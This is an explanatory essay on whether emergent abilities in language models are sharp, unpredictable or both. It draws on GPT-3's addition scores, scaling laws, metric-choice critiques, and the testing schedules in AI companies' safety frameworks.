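# Sharpness and unpredictability as separate criteria for emergent abilities in language models

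## What did the papers of 2022 mean by an emergent ability?

In research on language models, an ability is called emergent if small models fail at a task almost every time and larger models of the same design succeed at it. The term spread in 2022, mainly through a survey of examples by researchers at Google and three other institutions. From the start, it has implied both that performance on the task rises abruptly as models grow and that nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models. Writers tend to make these two claims together, but an abrupt rise describes the shape of a curve, while predictability also depends on the forecaster, who might have done better with another method or more data.

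### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a few digits. In GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020 and which provides the most familiar example of emergence, a token averages about 0.7 of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on a very large body of text so that the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually came next.

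Loss is the average error in these predictions. On a single token it is

loss = −log p(correct token),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one tenth costs 2.3, and certainty costs nothing. Averaging over a large sample of text gives the loss of the model. Lower is better, but zero is out of reach, because no reader of half a sentence can always know the next word.

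Scale means the size of a model or of its training. Researchers count it in parameters or in training compute, the total number of arithmetical operations that training takes (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls with scale along a power law. In its simplest form, with N for the number of parameters and with constants c and α that researchers fit to models they already have, the law is

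L(N) = (N/c)^α, where α is negative.

Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^α. For example, if α were −0.1, a model ten times the size would have about 79% of the loss, and a model a hundred times the size about 63%. The power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and predict the loss of a model it has not yet built. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues reported these trends for model size, amount of data and compute, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, followed the compute trend for two more orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it.

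### A score for three-digit addition

Loss averages over every kind of text, but most people who ask what a model can do want to know something narrower, such as whether it can add. To find out, a researcher needs a task, which is a set of questions with known answers, and a metric, which is a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score.

To test three-digit addition, Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs of whole numbers at random from 0 to 999 and asked for each sum in plain English. They scored answers by exact match, so a model that was off by one scored no better than a model that wrote nonsense. The prompt, meaning the text before the question, held fifty solved sums for the model to imitate. This method is called few-shot prompting, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The largest GPT-3 model got 80.4% of the sums right with fifty examples, 65.5% with one and 34.2%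 with none. Memorization probably explains little of this. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 sums and found only 17, and the wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a one, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer.

They ran the test on eight models with nearly the same architecture, each trained on 300 billion tokens and differing mainly in size. Models built and trained the same way at different sizes form a model family, and the set of sizes is the size grid. The few-shot scores were as follows, with counts calculated from the percentages.

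| Parameters | Step up from the previous size | Sums correct, of 2,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | – | 3 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 2.8× | 9 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 2.2× | 6 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.7× | 11 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 2.1× | 15 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 2.5× | 18 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 1.9× | 168 | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 13.5× | 1,608 | 80.4% |

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) condensed this row to three figures: under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion, and 80% at 175 billion. People usually cite the example in this form. Random guessing among the 1,999 possible answers would get about one sum in 2,000 right. The eighteen correct answers at 6.7 billion parameters are therefore above chance, but too few to make the model useful for addition.

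### How to read the curve

A scaling curve plots the score on one task against scale, with one point per model. The scale axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. For example, the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion. On a linear axis from zero to 175 billion, seven of the eight GPT-3 models would all fall in the leftmost 8%, where they would be hard to tell apart. Scaling laws are also expressed in ratios, so a logarithmic axis makes it easy to compare the task score with the loss.

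Plotted this way, the addition scores form what Ganguli and colleagues call a "hockey stick". The line stays flat along the bottom from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a more than fiftyfold increase, and then turns up steeply. On an ordinary axis, the same eight points would show a very short flat stretch, then the steepest climb between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, at about 1.2 percentage points per added billion. From there to 175 billion, the slope would drop to about 0.4. A rise can be abrupt per doubling of size without being abrupt per added parameter, so a claim of abruptness always depends on a unit of scale, even when the writer doesn't state it.

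The line between two points is also only a visual aid. Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the score could have risen anywhere in that gap. How to read a flat line depends on the score expected from chance. That score is close to zero for addition but 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a flat line at 25% on that test means the same as a flat line near zero on the addition plot.

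### From "more is different" to a definition

The word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes a whole whose behaviour is hard to work out from its parts. In an explainer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives ant colonies and market prices as examples. CSET notes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, since programmers specify the training procedure, not its results. Bommasani and colleagues used the word similarly in their 2021 report on what they called foundation models, to describe behaviour that arose without anyone constructing it.

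Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, wanted a narrower definition. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, his October 2021 reply to that report, he thought that its definition better described self-organisation. He defined emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that results from a quantitative change. His examples included ice melting as the temperature rises and GPT-3's arithmetic, which he noted had appeared with only a thirtyfold increase in model size. The slogan for this idea, "more is different", is the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt called phase transitions the "companion" to emergence and wrote that emergent behaviour often, though "not always", appears quickly at some threshold.

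By January 2022, Steinhardt had defined emergence as any qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and he used "phase transition" for the cases where the change is sharp. Uranium was a sharp case, because it sustains a chain reaction only above a critical mass. Specialisation was a more continuous one, because it deepens gradually as a society grows, but he still counted it as emergence. By this definition, GPT-3's addition is emergent simply because the largest model can add and the small ones cannot. Whether it is also a phase transition depends on how sharply the ability appears with scale. The definition does not require the change to have surprised anyone.

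In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a paper on how predictable large models are. They argued that overall loss falls so regularly with scale that developers can plan for it, which in their view removes much of the risk from a very expensive training run. Yet performance on a particular task "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". They considered the two findings compatible because a single task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while overall loss changes slowly. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a forecaster can know the seasonal average well and still be wrong about a particular day.

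The comparison with daily temperatures fits "unpredictably" much better than it fits "abruptly". Daily temperatures scatter above and below the average, so forecasts for any one day are likely to be off, but that scatter gives no reason to expect a quantity that has stayed near zero across six models to rise by 72 points between the last two. Ganguli and colleagues conceded that it was unclear when or why such jumps happen.

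Their examples of abrupt gains also differ in size and in the range of scale they cover. Besides addition, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, on which DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% below 6 billion parameters (chance is 25%) and 60% at 280 billion. Their last example was a set of Google models that write short programs. The success rate of these models rose from 6% to 13% as size roughly doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude. They therefore used "abruptly" both for a gain of seven points over a doubling of size and for a gain of about thirty points over a more than fortyfold increase. Without a stated range of scale, it is hard to say which is more abrupt.

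Ganguli and colleagues also used "unpredictable" loosely. They partly meant that people can type anything into a language model, so it may have abilities that stay unknown, even to its makers, until somebody tries the right input. They mentioned AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating a scaling curve, because researchers can only plot curves for tasks they have thought of.

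*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, June 2022) made the phrase famous. It takes its general idea of emergence from Steinhardt and Anderson, and counts an ability as emergent when larger language models have it but it is "not present in smaller models". The next sentence of the abstract uses "thus" to introduce the claim that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". The paper therefore treats unpredictability as a consequence of the definition rather than a second condition that an ability has to meet, but that inference is less secure than "thus" suggests.

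Wei and colleagues introduce abruptness separately, when they describe the scaling curve. Performance on an emergent ability stays near random guessing up to a critical scale, they write, and then rises well above it. They call this change a phase transition, which they define as a dramatic change that would not have been foreseen by examining smaller systems. Five months earlier, Steinhardt had used "phase transition" only for the sharp subset of emergent changes. Wei and colleagues apply it to emergent abilities in general and include unpredictability in its meaning.

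Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and four- and five-digit sums as emerging at 175 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model got only one in twelve of the three-digit addition problems right. So they count an ability as "present" when performance is clearly above chance, even if it is still unreliable.

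"Smaller" and "larger" are relative as well. The lowest threshold in the list is 40 million parameters, the size at which Google's LaMDA models began to benefit from writing out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. The highest is 540 billion, the size at which Google's PaLM first beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The threshold for a task also depends on the model family. On one arithmetic benchmark, performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed. Better training data, for instance, might produce the ability in a smaller model.

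The other half of the definition, "not present", can describe only the models and prompts tried so far, as the Word in Context result shows. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on this test, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google then scored above chance with a similar architecture and more scale.

Wei and colleagues also use "unpredictable" in the second sense, as Ganguli and colleagues do. They note that few-shot tasks are also unpredictable because nobody explicitly includes them in training, and that the full range of tasks models can do through few-shot prompting is probably unknown. Someone could accept this and still believe that, once a task has been identified, its performance curve is easy to extrapolate.

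### Sharpness and unpredictability get their names

In their 2023 critique, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the two ideas separate labels. They quoted the sentence with "thus" alongside the one with "unpredictably and abruptly" and said that together the quotations identify two defining properties: sharpness, a transition from not present to present that seems instantaneous, and unpredictability, a transition at a scale that seems unforeseeable. They repeated "seems" deliberately, since they went on to argue that the choice of metric produces both appearances.

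The word "collectively" in Schaeffer and colleagues' text matters because the two properties that most later discussion takes for granted, sharpness and unpredictability, come from two different papers. In the sentence they quote, Wei and colleagues describe an ability that is absent from smaller models, present in larger ones and not predictable by extrapolation, without mentioning how quickly it appears. The idea of speed comes from the word "abruptly" in the sentence by Ganguli and colleagues.

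Both properties need more precise definitions before anyone can test them. Sharpness is how abruptly the score rises over a stated range of scale. Unpredictability is the failure of a stated forecasting method, given stated data, to predict a larger model's score. In the addition example, the sharpness might be the rise from 0.9% to 80.4% between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. To show unpredictability, someone would also have to apply a forecasting rule to, say, the scores of the seven smaller models and get a badly wrong prediction for the eighth.

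CSET observes that the one-line definition does not directly mention suddenness, although Wei and colleagues clearly did not mean to include abilities that grow gradually. It also does not mention unpredictability, which they assert elsewhere. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at the age of five and gained them through a long series of small improvements. Read literally, the definition would make those abilities emergent.

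Suppose that Brown and colleagues had trained twenty more models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and that each had scored about four points higher than the one before. Three-digit addition would still be missing in the smaller models and present in the larger ones, so it too would pass the one-line test, but a plot of the results would show a steady rise that anyone could have extended by eye. This matters because people who cite the definition can mean the weak claim, which is true of very many skills, while their readers take them to mean the strong one.

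Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found at least four uses of "emergent" in research on language models. They list Wei and colleagues' definition separately from the version with sharpness and unpredictability. The other uses have no essential link to scale. In one, an emergent property is one that a model shows without explicit training for it, and in another, almost the reverse, it is one that the model learned from its training data.

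### The word since then

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe Wei and colleagues' definition as the first made for language models and the most used in the academic literature, though they report no consensus on what the term means. They read the definition as adding unpredictability and the magnitude of the improvement to the older ideas from physics. An improvement can be large without being sharp, as when a score climbs from chance to 80% in even steps over a thousandfold range of model sizes. But when they discuss the evidence, Berti and colleagues write that emergent abilities appear abruptly and are not a product of gradual improvement, which makes sharpness part of the concept even though it was not in the definition.

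Some researchers think the whole discussion has focused on the wrong evidence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use the complexity-science meaning of emergence, which requires a new, simpler description of a system that can replace the detailed one. By that standard, a jump to 80% on sums would not show whether the ability is emergent. One would have to find a compact mechanism inside the network, perhaps something that handles carrying, that explains the answers without reference to billions of separate parameters. Berti and colleagues take a similar view. An abrupt curve, they write, is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, and most of the 137 abilities that they credit Wei and colleagues with cataloguing have not been examined in this way.

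That stricter sense has not replaced the common one. In a 2024 article explaining the dispute to a general audience, Quanta Magazine took "emergent" to mean that an ability jumps suddenly and unpredictably, and used addition as its example. Specialists still disagree about which of those two properties matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Wei and colleagues a definition that includes the word "suddenly", and presents Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics as a challenge to the suddenness. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) treats unpredictability as one of the main marks of emergence, and presents the same argument as a challenge to unpredictability.

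## Can an ability be sharp but predictable, or gradual but surprising?

Both combinations occur, because sharpness depends only on the performance curve, while unpredictability also depends on the forecaster. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Predictable | Unpredicted |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp** | An athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle, for a coach who measures jump height | Three-digit addition in GPT-3, when first reported |
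| **Gradual** | GPT-3's scores on the question sets TriviaQA and PiQA | Predicting whether defendants will reoffend, before anyone tested language models on it |

The right-hand heading is "unpredicted" rather than "unpredictable" because the papers that report these abilities include no earlier forecast of them, which doesn't show that a forecast was impossible in either case.

### A case for each combination

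In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines someone learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. Their jumps get steadily higher with training, but their chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

Some invented numbers show why a coach could see this coming. Suppose the average jump starts at 80 cm and improves by 5 cm a month, and that individual jumps scatter around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Then

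chance of clearing the bar = Φ((h − 100)/5),

where h is the average height in centimetres and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The chance is 0.003% at the start, 0.1% after one month and 2% after two. It then climbs to 16%, 50% and 84% over the next three months. A coach who writes down only whether each jump cleared the bar has, after two months, a few successes among a great many failures, and little reason to expect a success rate of one half two months later. A coach with a tape measure has three averages on a straight line, 80, 85 and 90 cm, and can calculate the rest of the curve. The curve is equally sharp for both of them.

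Barak reports something similar in real neural networks. He and five colleagues trained networks to compute parities, that is, to decide whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd or even. The error dropped abruptly, while the networks' weights on the relevant positions changed more gradually. These changes were measured over training time rather than model size, and using the weights as an early sign would require knowing which positions were relevant.

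GPT-3's addition was also sharp, but when Brown and colleagues reported it, nobody had a finer measure from which to predict it. The six smallest models all scored below 1%. A straight line from the first of those scores to the sixth, on a logarithmic size axis, reaches about 1.5% at 175 billion parameters, where the actual score was 80.4%. This forecast fails badly, but it uses only the exact-match score. If someone finds a method that would have worked on the same small models, addition will count as sharp but predictable, even though none of the eight scores has changed. CSET cautions that Schaeffer and colleagues used smoother metrics to account for jumps that were already known, which leaves open whether anyone could have used those metrics in advance.

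The best evidence that an ability can be gradual but surprising is an experiment by Ganguli and colleagues on predicting recidivism, or whether a person who has been arrested will offend again. COMPAS, an algorithm that gives defendants a risk score, already makes this prediction. Ganguli and colleagues used data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models of increasing size to make the same prediction. They don't think language models should ever do this job, but they chose it because it shows how a harmful ability can appear where developers would not normally look.

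Accuracy increased with model size and reached 63% at 52 billion parameters, against 66% for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues also measured racial bias by comparing how often the models wrongly predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend. The ratio between these error rates rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters, reaching 1.5 in the largest model when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it included race. A fair algorithm would have a ratio of 1. COMPAS has a ratio of 1.92, although its error rates were higher than the model's for both groups. Ganguli and colleagues use the phrase "abrupt emergence" when introducing the experiment, but they describe accuracy as improving with size and the bias ratio as rising smoothly. They had not known beforehand that the models could do the task at all.

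Their paper contains a more benign example. They tested models similar to GPT-3 as recommendation systems, without giving them solved examples, and found that the models "surprisingly" got better at the task as they grew. They present this as an example of smooth scaling, so they call the ability both smooth and surprising. AI Dungeon, the game whose players got GPT-3 to discuss any topic, is a weaker example. It shows that an ability can go unnoticed until after release, but nobody plotted that ability against scale, so it might have been gradual or sharp.

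Nobody had made a forecast in any of these examples, so none failed, and better curve-fitting would not prevent this kind of surprise.

Forecasters can also be wrong about a gradual curve. Wei and colleagues point out that an ability may level off before it becomes good enough to use. Suppose a score has climbed five points with each doubling of model size, over six models, and then stops climbing. Someone who extends the line across three more doublings will overestimate the score by 15 points, even though the curve has no jump.

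The remaining combination, gradual and predictable, is the ordinary one. With only a few examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model set new records on TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions, and PiQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The previous record holders had been trained specifically for the task. Wei and colleagues say that such abilities are "not necessarily emergent", since their scaling curves are smooth and predictable. They still regard the results as important because they helped to turn the field from specialised models towards general-purpose ones. Someone who tracked only who held the record would have seen a sudden change at the model size that passed the old record, even though scores rose smoothly with size.

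### Does absence in small models rule out a forecast?

Wei and colleagues reason that because an ability is missing from small models, nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating those models' performance. This reasoning is sound if the forecaster has only the task score and every model so far has scored at chance. Many of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and on dozens of other BIG-Bench tasks even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Scores on the Word in Context test were also at chance until the largest PaLM model did better. From the earlier scores alone, a forecaster could not have told that test apart from the tasks that stayed at chance. When every score so far is at chance, performance could improve at the next model size, improve only at a hundred times that size, or never improve.

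The word "simply" limits the claim to this situation. But in their introduction, Wei and colleagues write that tasks without continuous improvement "cannot be predicted ahead of time", without mentioning the method of prediction. A lack of continuous improvement doesn't make a task unpredictable, because a forecaster may have other evidence.

A sharp rise in one model family's scores may be predictable from another family's results. On the BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3's scores rose at a smaller scale than LaMDA's. Someone who had seen GPT-3's curve would have had good reason to expect LaMDA's flat scores to rise too. They would have predicted the rise at about a fifth of the compute LaMDA needed, which is rough but much better than predicting no rise.

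The forecaster may also have a surrogate metric, a smoother quantity that can stand in for the score when models are small, as jump height does for the coach. Wei and colleagues found a candidate in the loss on correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. This loss fell even among small models whose scores were close to random and not rising. So the small models were getting better at the tasks, but their scores didn't show it.

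Wei and colleagues add, reasonably, that this result doesn't let anyone predict the scale at which the ability will appear. That would require a way to convert the surrogate into the score. The coach knows where the bar is and how much the jumps vary, but a researcher who sees the loss falling doesn't automatically know how far it has to fall before the model answers correctly.

A forecaster who plots scores against loss on general text instead of training compute still has to find the threshold. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on the MMLU exam against perplexity, the exponential of the loss, measured on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the Gopher and Chinchilla models, perplexity and training compute were so closely related that this plot looked much like the one against compute.

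In a Windows on Theory post, Barak gives a reason why the conversion may be hard to discover. Many tasks, particularly reasoning tasks, require several steps to all succeed. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. Researchers who know the steps and can test them separately can measure the model's progress before it can complete the whole task. But often they don't know how to divide a task into steps until it has been solved. Barak therefore concludes that even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

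That limit supports unpredictability much better than the inference introduced by "thus" does. An ability's absence from small models shows only that one source of evidence doesn't help predict it. Researchers still have to check, for each task, whether other sources do.

### What each property asks of a safety tester

If a dangerous ability, such as helping to build a weapon, is sharp, models can go from harmless to dangerous between one test and the next. Testers should therefore test at close intervals of scale and leave a safety margin by acting on a score well below the dangerous one. The margin might need to be wide. In GPT-3's addition results, none of the first seven models would have reached an alert level of 10%, and the eighth scored 80%. A good forecast reduces the testing needed, since testers can concentrate on the range where they expect the rise.

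If nobody predicted the ability, testing at close intervals helps only if somebody has already written a test for it. Testers therefore have to try many tasks and many ways of prompting, and prepare safeguards without waiting for a forecast that they will be needed. Preparation can be slow. CSET notes that developing and running trials of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks took almost a year after the model's release. Testing small models isn't enough, because many of the most surprising abilities appear only at large scale, according to Ganguli and colleagues. A model's abilities can also improve after training. CSET's example is the discovery that models do much better at mathematics when asked to think step by step.

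### Testing intervals in two safety frameworks

Some AI companies publish frameworks that state when they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. The early frameworks scheduled tests by multiples of scale. Google DeepMind's first framework, which the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Applied to GPT-3, the compute rule would have added one test between the 13- and 175-billion-parameter models, at about 78 billion. We don't know whether that test would have shown addition at an intermediate level of accuracy, because Brown and colleagues trained no model between those two sizes.

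Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between tests and a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that tests should give warning while models were still at about one-sixth of the scale that called for stronger safeguards. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not produce such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company thought this posed minimal risk as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

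A safety margin expressed in scale is a remedy for sharpness, but it depends on predictability. To say that a model would have to be six times larger to reach a dangerous level, one has to forecast what a model of that size would do. Without a forecast the margin is a guess, and the claim that abilities improve smoothly offers the least reassurance about the abilities that make a margin necessary.

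The timing rules in the 2026 versions do not use multiples of compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, requires a Risk Report covering both evaluations and safeguards every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the model needs another assessment if its abilities have grown enough to undermine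 the case for accepting the risk. Size is only one of the factors the company considers when deciding this.

Compute is an imperfect guide to ability, which is a good argument against requiring tests each time training compute grows by a set multiple. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more than twice as many parameters, and more training compute, stayed close to chance. A rule based on compute would also miss gains from better prompting. But testing at fixed time intervals doesn't limit how much scale can grow between tests. In six months one developer might double its training compute and another might multiply it by ten, and the second is much more likely to pass through a sharp rise in ability without testing during it. Testing before release ensures that the company measures the model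 it is about to sell, but by then the ability exists and the company's own staff may already be using it.

Google DeepMind deals with the gap between tests more directly with what it calls alert thresholds, which are meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is fast enough to make its safety buffer inadequate. Choosing a threshold again requires an estimate of how quickly the ability can rise.

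Neither framework has an equally definite rule for abilities that nobody has foreseen, and it's hard to see what such a rule would be. Google DeepMind names four areas of risk (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment), and commits to looking for others and learning from what happens after release. It also says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Both companies are candid about these limits, but they leave part of the preparation until after the ability has appeared.

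Testing more often also leaves the same people less time to search thoroughly. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. It explained that its latest evaluations had finished three days late because its teams were refining their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Some of its evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps. The longer interval gives testers more time to find unexpected abilities, but it also doubles the time between checks for a sharp rise.

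## How is sharpness measured, and what does the score depend on?

Most claims that an ability appears sharply are based on someone looking at a plot. Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to make their list of emergent tasks, and two of them agreed on every task that they labelled emergent. They conceded that what counts as "near-random" performance is a matter of judgement. Forty tasks fitted none of their categories, some because they had too few questions to give a readable curve.

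### Breakthroughness and linearity

The researchers behind BIG-Bench had proposed two formulas that need no human judge. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate them. List a task's scores in order of model scale and take the steps between neighbouring scores. Then

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

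where I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score comes from a larger model than the highest.

The two formulas differ only in how much the largest steps affect them, since a single huge step dominates the mean but does not change the median. Breakthroughness is high when most steps are tiny and one or two produce nearly all the gain. Linearity is highest when all the steps are equal. Both formulas give 7 for a score that climbs in seven equal steps. If the same gain comes in one step and the other six are flat, linearity falls to √7, or about 2.6, and breakthroughness becomes infinite because the median step is zero.

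GPT-3's eight scores on three-digit addition come close to that extreme. The seven steps between them, in percentage points, are 0.30, −0.15, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 7.5 and 72. The total gain is 80.25 points and the median step is 0.25, so breakthroughness is 321. Linearity is 2.9.

Both formulas use scale only to put the models in order. The step from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters counts the same as the step from 13 to 175 billion, so the result depends heavily on which sizes developers chose to train. Neither formula involves a forecast. A high breakthroughness value only means that the gain came in a few steps, although Berti and colleagues describe tasks with high values as ones where performance "jumped unpredictably".

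The formula can also give a different result from judging the curve by eye. Berti and colleagues name three BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness: spotting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic. Wei and colleagues list the chemical elements task as smoothly increasing, perhaps because they were looking at different models.

### How a smooth loss becomes a sharp score

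Both formulas start from scores, and a score already contains a choice of metric. Schaeffer and colleagues built a small mathematical model to show how much that choice can do. They assume that with N parameters, a model's loss on each token of the answer is (N/c)^α, the same kind of power law that describes loss on text in general, although any smooth decline would do. By the definition of loss, the chance of getting one token right is

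p = exp(−loss).

Exact match requires every token to be right. As with the steps in Barak's multi-step tasks, the chances multiply if the tokens are independent, so the chance of a perfect answer of k tokens is

p^k = exp(−k × loss).

The following table uses invented losses that fall by three quarters with each tenfold increase in model size. Loss on the answer to a sum can get close to zero, unlike loss on ordinary text, because the question determines the answer. The last column gives the expected number of wrong tokens, k(1 − p).

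| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All ten tokens right | Wrong tokens, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 4 | 2% | about 0% | 9.8 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 6.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 2.2 |
| 100 billion | 0.0625 | 94% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.0156 | 98% | 86% | 0.2 |

The chance of getting one token right rises by 35 percentage points in the first step. Exact match barely changes in that step, then rises by 45 points between 10 and 100 billion parameters. Every step divides these imaginary models' loss by four, so nothing special happens to them at 10 billion parameters.

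The number of wrong tokens is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It falls from the first step onwards. As answers get longer, exact match shrinks geometrically, while edit distance grows roughly in proportion to length.

A longer answer does not make the exact-match curve steeper on a logarithmic axis. Under a power law, multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect as using a smaller model, so the ten-token curve is the one-token curve moved to the right. The chance of a correct answer reaches 50% at about 2 billion parameters for one token and about 84 billion for ten. The exact-match scores in the table start flat because the smallest models lie on the lower tail of the ten-token curve. Breakthroughness is nearly the same for exact match (3.7)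 and single tokens (3.6) because only one of the four steps is flat.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and so is the assumption in their appendix that every token is equally hard. The formula still works for a single question if the model samples its answer token by token, because the chance of the correct string is then exactly the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. The error comes from using one average loss for a whole test. Suppose the average is 0.25, as in the middle row of the table, but half the questions are easy, with a loss of 0.05, and half are hard, with a loss of 0.45. The model then answers 61% of the easy questions and 1% of the hard ones perfectly, or 31% overall, while the formula predicts 8%. On a test with a wide mix of difficulty, exact match rises earlier and more gradually than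 the formula predicts.

Multiple-choice tests can also distort sharpness. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade gives a question 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes benchmarks more generally as measuring how often a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. The average over many questions jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same scale.

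### The number of test questions

In the table, the model with 1 billion parameters gets a ten-token answer right 0.0045% of the time, or about once in 22,000 questions. A test of 100 questions cannot give a score between 0% and 1%, and the model has less than a 0.5% chance of getting even one question right, so it will almost certainly score 0%.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit resolution and compare it to estimating a coin's chance of heads. After one toss, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and after two it can only be 0, a half or 1. Exact match gives one result per question, so a test with 100 questions gives 100 results. If each answer has ten tokens, scoring every token gives 1,000 results from the same test. The token results aren't fully independent, but they make it easier to tell a weak model from a useless one.

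Using few test questions also inflates breakthroughness. Suppose Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on 100 sums instead of 2,000, and each model had answered its true share correctly, rounded to the nearest whole question. The scores would have been 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 8 and 80. More than half the steps between scores would be zero, so breakthroughness would go from 321 to infinity without any change in the models. Some published curves use even fewer questions. A BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, has 32, so each answer is worth about three percentage points. They say the small number of questions may add noise.

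### The same answers under another metric

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump, but edit-distance scores on the same answers improved smoothly with model size.

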